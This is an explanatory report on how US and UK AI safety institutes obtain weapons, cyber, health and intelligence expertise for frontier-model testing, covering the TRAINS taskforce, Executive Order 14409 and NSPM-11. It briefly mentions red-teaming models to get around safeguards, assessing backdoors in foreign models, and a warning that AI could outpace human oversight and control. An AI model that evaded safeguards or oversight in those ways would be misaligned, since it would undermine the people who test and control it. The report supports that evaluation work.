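# How national AI safety institutes draw on defence, health and intelligence agencies

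## Why does a national AI safety institute need other agencies?

A national AI safety institute is a government body that evaluates frontier AI models and advises the state on their risks. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They can write software, explain a laboratory procedure and draft a letter, though they weren't built specifically for any of these tasks. The UK and the US announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten countries besides the UK.

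### What the institutes do and what they cannot do

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical bodies with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI. It identifies testing as central to all their other work, including research, standards and dealings with other countries. In a pre-deployment evaluation, staff test a model before its developer releases it. They measure, for example, how much it could help with a cyberattack or dangerous biology, and how easily a user can get around its safeguards. The findings help the developer fix problems and help ministers understand what is coming. Sometimes an institute advises the head of government directly, as when the UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham,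 on 29 November 2026.

Most national AI safety institutes have no power to block a model's release, so they depend on developers' goodwill. Araujo and colleagues think this lack of power has helped them, because a small expert body that grants no licences avoids a good deal of procedure and politics. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of any statutory power to obtain models, or to restrict or halt their deployment, as one of the gaps in the UK's arrangements. The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose page on the institute's current tasks, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes its agreements with developers as voluntary. The hacking tests that the White House finalised in August 2026 are also voluntary,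 as Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*.

An institute that relies on companies' goodwill for access to models can lose it for reasons that have nothing to do with the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading US companies to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The testers regained access after 17 days. The main exception to this pattern of voluntary access is the European Union, whose AI Office regulates the AI market as well as evaluating models.

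National AI safety institutes cannot forbid anything, so they have to persuade companies and ministers, and to do that they have to be right. On questions of national security, this takes knowledge that the institutes mostly do not have.

### Who knows what

Governments placed the first institutes in civilian departments. The British one began in the science ministry, the American one sits under the Department of Commerce, and the Japanese one belongs to an IT promotion agency under the economy ministry. NIST, the Commerce agency that houses the American institute, writes widely used cybersecurity standards, but none of these hosts runs a weapons laboratory or tracks foreign spies. An institute could not easily build expertise in weapons or espionage on its own. Britain's AI Security Institute, among the best funded, reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff,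 while the US Department of Energy brought ten national laboratories to a single interagency group in 2024.

An institute's own staff specialise in how models behave. Testing models takes skill, and a poor tester will miss things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, mentions models that reportedly performed better at hacking than pre-deployment tests had measured, once outsiders gave them better supporting software.

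Other parts of the state have the rest of the knowledge an AI safety institute needs. Defence and nuclear laboratories understand weapons, including the steps at which people who try to make one tend to fail. Health agencies know how a disease spreads, how soon doctors would notice an outbreak and what they could do about it. Cyber agencies watch live attacks and see which defences work. Intelligence agencies know who is trying to cause such harm. The Commons committee records that in October 2026 Ken McCallum, head of the British security service MI5, described rogue actors' interest in AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. Which agency does what varies by country. In the US, for instance, the nuclear weapons laboratories belong to the Department of Energy.

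A tester might ask an unreleased model how to carry out a chemical synthesis that has both medical and military uses, and get a fluent, detailed answer. The tester must then judge whether that answer would help a real attacker.

The institute can measure how often the model answers and how often it is correct. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a standardised test of 600 ambiguous chemistry questions that it built with the US institute. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally right about half the time, with the best right about 67% of the time. The models also answered most of the questions that they had flagged as dual-use, meaning that the same answer could serve good or harmful ends.

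A score of 67% is hard to interpret on its own. The model may be nearly useless to an attacker if its wrong answers include the steps on which a synthesis succeeds or fails, but a great help if they are only slips that any chemist would correct. A weapons chemist can tell which is the case. Intelligence officers and police then have to judge whether any hostile group could get the equipment and regulated materials and carry out the procedure. Health agencies know best how quickly hospitals would recognise the symptoms, which partly determines how much harm would follow.

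Specialists put such answers together in a threat model, which is a structured account of who might cause a harm, by what steps, with what resources, and where AI would help them. The last item depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other tools available to them. FedScoop defines uplift against what the person already knows, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares people who have the model with people who have, say, only the internet. If a novice learns from a chatbot what a search engine would have shown just as fast, that counts as uplift under FedScoop's definition but not under the report's.

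Measuring uplift also requires weapons experts. For legal and safety reasons, researchers usually give volunteers a harmless stand-in for the real task, such as culturing low-risk bacteria or synthesising a pharmaceutical. Someone who knows the real task has to judge whether the stand-in is close enough. Results so far are mixed, so they still leave much to expert judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. It also cites earlier studies that found little or no effect, though those had small samples and used models that soon fell out of date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* proposes pairing uplift studies with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. Setting a threshold requires an estimate of the eventual harm, which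 model tests do not provide.

An institute can test how well an AI system hacks, but it is much harder to tell from the results how AI will affect the number and severity of real attacks. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. Recorded attacks have increased, but better detection could explain some of the increase, and incident reports rarely let anyone attribute an attack to AI with confidence. The agencies that respond to incidents have the best chance of working out how much of the increase is real and whether AI contributed to it.

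### Why the knowledge does not flow

The most obvious barrier is secrecy. Classified information is information whose release could harm national security, so governments restrict it to people with a security clearance, which they grant after a background check. An engineer who joins an institute from an AI company will usually arrive without a clearance. Even cleared staff may handle secret material only in approved rooms and on approved computers, where frontier models do not normally run.

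Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that specialists from the US National Nuclear Security Administration had been red-teaming a model made by the AI company Anthropic since April of that year, which means they tested it by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. Its *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* explains that information about nuclear weapons is so sensitive that a private company struggles to evaluate the risk alone. After a year of tests, the agency had a list of warning signs that Anthropic could use to spot dangerous conversations, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The agency could share this list while keeping the weapons knowledge behind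 it secret.

Separate legal mandates divide the work further. An agency may do only what its government has assigned to it, and most of the relevant mandates predate language models. Under NIST's list of tasks, the US institute leads "unclassified" evaluations and coordinates with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence bodies, which leaves classified evaluations for another body to lead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that scientists who study how far AI helps with weapon-making, or who publish their findings, risk breaching national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.

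Agencies are funded according to their mandates. The Department of Energy brought its laboratories to an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Each member lends its own experts, infrastructure and resources, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. A laboratory that lends a weapons chemist for a month loses a month of that chemist's work on its own mission, and another department may well get the credit.

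An unreleased model is a valuable commercial secret, and a developer that shares it voluntarily will want to know who sees the test results. According to slides that NIST (2026) prepared for an advisory committee in March, the US institute's memoranda with frontier developers provide privileged access to models before and after release, confidential sharing of results, and a waiver of the usual terms of service so that testers may try to break the safeguards. The slides also list distributing findings to partners across the national security community as a goal of the taskforce. A developer might reasonably ask how widely confidential results could be shared under that goal, and the slides do not explain.

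### Four ways to obtain expertise

An institute that lacks knowledge it needs can borrow staff, commission work, set up a joint group, or hand the task to an agency that has the knowledge. Governments combine these arrangements freely, but the arrangements differ in where the expertise ends up and who makes the final judgement.

Institutes usually borrow expertise through secondment, the temporary posting of staff from one organisation to another. A virologist from a defence laboratory who spends a year at an institute can tell its testers which questions are worth asking. Secrecy rules still apply, so the virologist may have to guide colleagues who lack security clearance towards a good question without explaining why it is good. Institutes also gain this kind of knowledge by hiring people from the agencies. The UK institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was formerly chief AI officer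 at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

When an institute commissions work, it gets a product it can use. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, came out of a research agreement between Scale and the US institute. Scale is a company, but an institute can make a similar arrangement with a national laboratory. The government chose the subject, and Scale had experts write the questions and kept them private, because models score misleadingly well on tests that have circulated widely. Such work can be slow. The partners announced the agreement in February 2025 and published their first benchmark 20 months later, while developers release new models every few months.

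In a joint group, each agency keeps its own people, money and secrets but contributes to shared tests. The main example is TRAINS, which the US institute chairs. Its tasks include joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. Because members commit little at the start, such a group is easy to join but also easy to neglect, so the number of members doesn't show how much testing they do together.

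The last option is to hand the testing to another agency. In June 2026 US Executive Order 14409 did this for part of the cyber testing. It tasks national security agencies with building a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models pass the threshold to count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers are then asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive the model. Handing over the testing removes most of the trouble with clearances, since the people who hold the secrets also run the test. But those agencies then need staff who understand how models behave, which is knowledge the institute already had. Outsiders also find it harder to check the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier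 AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake.

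## Which US agencies take part, and on whose authority?

The order that put the NSA director in charge of the threshold for hacking tests is one of a series of executive-branch directives that began in October 2024. Because none of them is an act of Congress, a later administration can revoke any of them on its own. In June 2026, President Trump revoked the memorandum that had set out which agency tests for which danger. The US institute has kept most of its formal role throughout, but its position among the other agencies has changed considerably.

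### The 2024 memorandum

President Biden set out the original division of labour in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. He made the institute the government's main contact for AI developers and told it to lead voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models before release. The tests were to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act harmfully on their own. The Department of Energy led on nuclear risk instead, including the unclassified part.

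Other agencies were to build classified tests in their own fields. Biden gave the NSA 120 days to develop rapid tests of how much a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The NSA's AI Security Center was responsible for the work and had to coordinate with the institute.

The Department of Energy had the most engineering work to do. Through the National Nuclear Security Administration, it was to set up facilities that could run both classified and unclassified tests, with automated evaluations and an interface for human red-teamers. It also needed technical and legal means of moving a company's model into those facilities quickly and securely. The department had 30 days to finish a first evaluation after receiving a model at the right classification level. Where appropriate, it was to test the model again after modifications that might make it more capable, such as extra training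 on a narrow subject.

Biden moved more slowly on chemical and biological weapons. He gave the energy and homeland security departments and the institute 210 days to draw up a roadmap for classified tests, and told the energy department to start a pilot project. Homeland security would supply information about threats and help the others interpret results. The roadmap had to include safeguards to prevent the evaluations from being mistaken for work on offensive weapons, which was sensible because treaties ban chemical and biological weapons outright.

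Any agency that conducted or funded safety tests of AI systems also had to send the institute its results within 30 days of finishing. If an agency concluded that a model could do significant harm to public safety, the institute would tell the developer. The institute also had to report to the president at least once a year on what the assessments had found. These provisions entitled a small civilian office to see nearly all the test results, but the duty to share was subject to the rules on classified information, and an institute with few cleared staff might have received little detail about the NSA's findings.

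Biden also barred the institute from evaluating AI systems that the government was considering for its own national security work, a limit that became important later. Each agency that wanted to use such a system would evaluate it itself.

Hardly any of this was due while Biden was in office. The NSA and the energy department had 120 days, until 21 February 2025, a month after he left, and the other testing deadlines were later. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that Trump revoked Biden's broader 2023 AI order on 20 January 2025. He left the memorandum in place for another sixteen months, but it is hard to tell from outside how much of the memorandum agencies carried out in that time. At least the nuclear work had begun before the memorandum, as specialists had been red-teaming Anthropic's model since April 2024.

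### The TRAINS Taskforce

The institute announced the TRAINS Taskforce, which it would chair, on 20 November 2024, four weeks after the memorandum. NIST presented it as a way to carry out the whole-of-government approach that Biden had ordered, with departments sharing knowledge and work. The founding members from the defence department were the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the armed forces. The energy department and ten of its national laboratories also joined, as did the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, joined from the health department.

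Their shared remit is wider than the one Biden gave the institute. It covers critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities as well as nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks. Members are also supposed to develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks together.

NIST has described the members' contributions only in general terms. The 2024 memorandum is more specific about what some of them could offer: classified cyber tests from the NSA, nuclear facilities and data from the Department of Energy, and knowledge of chemical and biological threats from the Department of Homeland Security. CISA's job was to apply the institute's guidance to critical infrastructure.

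NIH's role is less obvious. Biden's memorandum gave the health department some work on biological risk, but mostly on using AI and computing power for biosafety, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. NIH can supply biologists who know what is hard to do in a laboratory. It does not run the national response to an outbreak, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which tracks outbreaks, was not among the taskforce's founding agencies. The taskforce therefore began with much better access to knowledge about weapons than about how an epidemic would unfold.

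One of the ten laboratories, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, announced its two representatives in December 2024. They were Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist who led the AI literacy group at the laboratory's AI centre, and Nathan Hodas, who led the laboratory's investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). Baweja said that the taskforce would let experts evaluate models before deployment and work out whether people could use them for harm. Going by the laboratory's description, both representatives worked on AI rather than on weapons. They could call on colleagues who know about nuclear materials or pathogens, but the list of member laboratories does not show whether those colleagues have ever tested a model.

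In May 2026 NIST said that more than ten agencies were taking part, but it did not name the new ones. How much the group has grown depends on how one counts the founders. NIST's original summary named six bodies. The fuller list has eight if one counts a department and the offices inside it separately, and many more if one includes the laboratories.

NIST's announcement also has no figures for staff, funding, joint tests or models tested. Some of this has to stay secret, but publishing only the number of joint tests would reveal very little.

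### A new name and the AI Action Plan

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. CAISI continued to chair TRAINS.

Much of Biden's design survives in the remit that NIST now publishes. The institute is still industry's main point of contact for testing, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations. Its remit no longer includes privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression, which Biden had wanted testing to address where appropriate. It now concentrates on "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as those from cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Models that act on their own are no longer among the examples, although the wording could still cover them.

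The institute has also taken on work that Biden's memorandum did not give it. It now assesses the AI systems of foreign adversaries, including possible backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to control or spy on a system. In 2026, for example, it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. The institute also represents the US abroad against foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome. It coordinates its evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. NIST's list of these partners includes no health agency, even though NIH helped found the taskforce.

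The AI Action Plan, a policy agenda, followed in July 2025. It contains nearly a hundred federal actions, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on a later science programme. The institute's tasks under the plan included leading evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, together with agencies that know about weapons and cyberattacks, and keeping those evaluations up to date. The administration had thrown out most of Biden's AI policy, but this work was close to what he had asked for.

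The institute renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to reflect the Action Plan, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, and in May 2026 it added agreements with the three companies named in that title. In the spring of 2026 it had agreements with most of the leading American developers, a growing taskforce, and the backing of both a presidential memorandum and the Action Plan. Within five weeks it had lost the memorandum's backing, and other agencies had taken charge of the most urgent tests.

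### Who decides under Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Much of it is about defending government networks, and it also sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury for software vulnerabilities. Section 3 deals with frontier models and involves different officials at different steps.

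Three cabinet members share the main job: the treasury secretary, the defence secretary acting through the NSA director, and the homeland security secretary acting through the CISA director. (The order uses "Secretary of War", a secondary title that the defence secretary has used since September 2025.) Within 60 days they had to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary framework under which developers would submit models. They had to consult the White House chief of staff through the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, and the commerce secretary through the director of NIST. The order does not name the US institute, which can take part only through NIST's director.

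The order makes all three agencies jointly responsible for both the benchmark and the disclosure framework. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, puts the NSA first among the agencies responsible for the benchmark and the Treasury first for the framework, and that may well be how the work has been done in practice.

The NSA director, rather than all three parties, then determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director must consult the national cyber director, the science adviser, the CISA director and, as appropriate, others from the defence department. These consultees do not include Commerce or the Treasury, even though the Treasury helps to develop the benchmark. NIST's director therefore has a right to comment on how the agencies build the benchmark but no stated right to comment on the threshold, although the NSA director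 may still ask for comments.

Developers may "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a particular model meets the threshold, but the order does not specify which official answers them. The Federation of American Scientists reads the order as giving this role to the NSA director also. Who decides matters little if the benchmark produces a clear score. It matters more if a model lands near the line, or does well only with elaborate supporting software, because someone then has to use judgement.

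The government gets access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", such as a bank or a utility that needs to fix its own systems early. The government helps choose those partners. The public release may come much later. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days of government access.

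Section 3 ends with a provision that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, so the government cannot use it to require developers to get permission before they develop or release a model. This limits the NSA's new role, since the director can declare a model "covered" but cannot use the order to keep it off the market. But the provision applies only to section 3, and the government has other powers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. Developers who remember this may feel less free to decline than the word "voluntary" suggests.

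### What changed for the institute

On paper, the NSA's mandate under the order does not conflict with the institute's. The institute leads unclassified evaluations, and cybersecurity is the first risk on its list, while the benchmark in the order is classified. Both bodies can test the same model for the same ability, but only the institute can show its test material to outsiders. Biden had already assigned classified cyber testing to the NSA in 2024.

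Trump's order did change who receives the results and what depends on them. Under Biden's memorandum, the NSA coordinated with the institute, sent it the results within 30 days, and left it to deal with the developer. Under Trump's order, the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the institute has no particular right to see them. Whether a model gets a special status now also depends on a classified score, while the institute's unclassified result has no defined effect on that status. In effect, at least for hacking, the institute has gone from being the hub of the system to being one of several bodies that the lead agencies consult.

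The order covers only cyber abilities, so it gives the NSA no authority over tests for biological, chemical or nuclear risk, where the agency would have less to offer anyway.

The Congressional Research Service also points out that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves open which organisations should do technical work such as building the benchmark. The institute already employs people who test models, and the NSA could borrow them. That would give the institute more influence than its place in the order implies, but it would depend on the two agencies choosing to cooperate, whereas the 2024 memorandum had required them to.

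### Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026, three days after the order, Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which rescinds and replaces Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". Biden's memorandum had covered both the risks of frontier models in general and the government's own use of AI for national security. NSPM-11 is almost entirely about the government's own use, which Biden had kept outside the institute's remit.

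Biden addressed his memorandum to the secretaries of commerce and health, among many others. Trump addressed his to the defence, energy, homeland security, treasury and state departments, the intelligence chiefs, the FBI and several White House officials. Commerce, which houses the institute, and Health, which houses NIH, are not on Trump's list, so neither department has tasks in his memorandum.

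The new memorandum replaced the old one, and its published text omits the duty to send test results to the institute within 30 days, the annual reports to the president, the energy department's instructions on nuclear testing and the plan for classified chemical and biological tests. Some of this work may continue under a classified annex, which Trump ordered within 90 days, or under the authority agencies already have by law, such as the energy department's authority over nuclear secrets. But outsiders can no longer learn from a presidential document which agency is responsible for testing what a commercial model knows about, say, nerve agents.

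Memorandum 11 does give the security agencies several new tasks that bear on testing:

- The defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence, and the NSA director through the AI Security Center, were to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. These may include sharing intelligence about threats, joint red-teaming, help with vetting staff, and protection against theft of models.
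- The defence secretary, through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing AI for national security use.
- The Director of National Intelligence was to give priority to collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens the US.
- The science adviser and the budget director were to plan secure computing facilities for the security agencies, including an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

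The first two were due within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. The partnerships overlap with the institute's work. A developer might now do red-teaming with the institute under one agreement and with the NSA under another. The memorandum calls for agencies to coordinate their dealings with industry only "when practicable".

Another provision could affect whether testers get access. Trump told the security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no supplier should be able to switch off an AI system that the military depends on. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing arrangements, so an agency could stop buying from a developer and still have grounds to keep testing its models.

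NIST had described the TRAINS taskforce as carrying out Biden's memorandum, which is no longer in force, and neither Order 14409 nor Memorandum 11 mentions it. Neither document forbids agencies to keep working together, and the institute's published remit still includes coordinating evaluations with most of the same partners, so the taskforce can continue under that remit. But a presidential instruction no longer prevents member agencies from using their specialists elsewhere.

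### The August framework

The three lead departments had until 1 August 2026 to finish the benchmark and the framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that a White House official said the departments had met the deadline. Talks with the industry about next steps were under way.

The administration did not publish the framework, name the models likely to fall under it or announce when testing would begin. Most of what outsiders know comes from press reports, collected in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent joint comments on a draft. They asked the government not to interfere with a common experiment during development, in which a company compares two versions of a model, and the White House agreed. Two months after an order made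 CISA's parent department a joint leader of the work, officials were still settling what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations.

The framework reportedly applies only to proprietary models with the most advanced cyber abilities. Leaving out open models makes practical sense, because the government cannot arrange 30 days of early access with a developer that has already put its model on the internet. But it leaves a gap that could widen, because anyone who downloads a capable open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. The institute has been assessing open-weight models from China, so a rough division of work may be forming by default, in which the NSA tests unreleased American models and the institute tests foreign ones that anyone can download.

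Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask how it would classify models as national security risks, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days. Members of Congress had to ask which agencies decide, which suggests that little of the arrangement is public.

### The autumn pact and another change of name

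On 29 September 2026 Trump announced the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a pact with the leading AI companies. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, although Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists xAI instead of SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls to make sure their models behave as intended, and outside auditors to check those controls. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". It states no penalties, and companies can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

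The pact runs alongside government testing and does not replace it. An auditor checks whether a company's controls work, but would not normally have the secret knowledge needed to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon.

A few days later Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new White House task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). In early December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates for the pact. By 31 December 2026 each company is to have a team that monitors model safety, an external auditor under contract and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board-level review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, *White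 House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

The task force complicates the question of who speaks to industry for the government. The institute remains the official first contact for testing and joint research, but the companies' chief safety promises now go through a body under the country's top intelligence official, and their most sensitive cyber tests go through a process in which the NSA director sets the standard.

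On the day of the pact, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of a new era. NIST's general page on AI had its new title by the following day, and during the autumn the safety institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026) that the defence department renamed its AI office, a founding member of TRAINS, on 13 November.

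The new term does not change anyone's powers. *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (Free Press Journal, 2026) explains that the order covers official communications and leaves existing laws unchanged. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the term. The main effect so far is confusion. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. Anyone who searches for the institute's work also has to try three names.

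### The position in December 2026

The table lists the main participants and the public basis for their roles. "TRAINS" in the last column means the agency is a founding member. Membership shows willingness to help, but since June 2026 it has no longer rested on a presidential memorandum.

| Agency | What it contributes | Basis for its role |
|---|---|---|
| US institute (Commerce, within NIST) | Leads unclassified evaluations, chairs TRAINS, assesses foreign models, acts as industry's main contact for testing | Remit under the commerce secretary; AI Action Plan; Order 14409 requires consultation with Commerce through NIST's director, but not on the threshold |
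| NSA (defence department) | Helps develop the classified cyber benchmark, sets the threshold for covered models, works with companies on security | Order 14409, section 3; Memorandum 11; TRAINS |
| Defence department's AI office | Not public in any detail | TRAINS |
| Homeland Security, with CISA | Helps develop the benchmark and framework; CISA's director advises on the threshold; knowledge of chemical and biological threats | Order 14409, section 3, for cyber; TRAINS for the rest |
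| Treasury | Helps develop the benchmark and framework, leads the vulnerability clearinghouse | Order 14409, sections 2 and 3 |
| Energy department and ten national laboratories | Nuclear and radiological expertise, secure facilities, scientists and AI specialists | TRAINS; Memorandum 11 for partnerships with companies; the 2024 instructions on nuclear testing have lapsed |
| National Institutes of Health | Presumably biomedical expertise; details not public | TRAINS |
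| Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence on foreign AI, test methods for national security use, leadership of the Super Intelligence Force | Memorandum 11; appointment by the president |
| National cyber director and science adviser (White House) | Advice on the benchmark, the framework and the threshold | Order 14409, section 3 |

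## How does the UK institute work with security and health bodies?

The UK institute is part of the science ministry. Its ties with intelligence agencies, defence scientists and police rest largely on ministerial announcements and on who holds the senior posts. This arrangement is looser than the American one, in which presidents have specified in writing which agency tests for which danger. Announcements show only what ministers intended, so it helps to distinguish what they promised in 2025 from the work the institute has since described.

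### From taskforce to Security Institute

The institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up inside government under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. The taskforce's advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Sunak held an international AI summit at Bletchley Park.

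Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, changed the institute's name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of defence and foreign ministers. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

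Ten days later, Kyle gave Parliament a fuller list of partners in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025). The institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) and "the national security community", and build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and domestic security. Kyle wanted the institute to test models from any country, whether open or closed, and to share the research with allies.

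### A directorate, not an agency

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so it is part of the ministry rather than a separate legal body. DSIT's accounting officer system statement, which sets out who answers for public money, lists the separate bodies that the department oversees. The list includes the Met Office and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), but not the institute (DSIT, 2026).

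This matters for accountability. The head of the Met Office answers to Parliament for its spending. Inside the core department, authority runs from the permanent secretary, the department's most senior official, through directors general to directors. No founding Act of Parliament fixes the institute's purpose or protects its independence, so a minister can rename it and change its priorities in a press release, as Kyle did. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could give it the power to make companies hand over their models.

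The institute's funding is more secure than its legal position. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) sets aside £240 million for the institute from its research budget for the four years from April 2026, an average of £60 million a year. The AI Security Institute reports £66 million a year, which may include spending outside the research budget. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not give a period for this spending. If the institute spends the money over the same four years, the average rises to £90 million a year.

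The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and has over £15 million for research grants. These resources and its access to unreleased models are what it can offer partners who know far more than it does about weapons and hostile states.

### The National Cyber Security Centre and GCHQ

The NCSC is the public-facing part of GCHQ. It advises organisations on how to protect their systems and helps them when someone breaks in, so it sees real attacks. The institute tests what models can do, often before anyone else can use them. In his announcements, Kyle mentions only that the institute draws on the NCSC's expertise, but a warning about the next generation of models would be just as useful to the NCSC.

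Andy Burnham, the current prime minister, drew on both the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) when he gave evidence on 30 November 2026 to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Burnham read from a letter the institute had sent him the day before, in which it warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though the letter's writers were "highly uncertain". He then said, citing the NCSC, that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to it in November than in the previous six months combined.

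The second figure counts reports, so some of the rise may come from victims who have learned to look for signs of AI. Burnham had heard from both bodies, but they may not have conferred with each other first.

Other teams in the institute's own department, DSIT, also need its findings. In June 2025 the government moved responsibility for cyber security to DSIT from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government. DSIT is therefore now responsible for protecting public services from hackers, as well as for testing how well AI models can hack. It reports that it has worked closely with the NCSC, regulators and industry in response to major cyber incidents at British firms.

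More bodies will soon join them. Healey's October package included £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to improve the country's defences, and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Both will need to know which attacks AI will soon make easy, and the institute is an obvious source for this. But they will compete with it for specialists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri give growing competition from other public bodies as one reason the institute should look for work beyond pre-deployment testing.

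### Defence scientists and the Laboratory for AI Security Research

Dstl is the defence ministry's science organisation. Its scientists at Porton Down work on protection against chemical and biological weapons. The government gave the partnership the broad purpose of assessing the risks posed by frontier AI. Neither of the February 2025 announcements mentions a budget, staff numbers or a first project.

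Dstl has its own reasons to take part. British forces may face opponents who use frontier models, and may want to use such models themselves. An evaluation designed for one of these problems may not help with the other.

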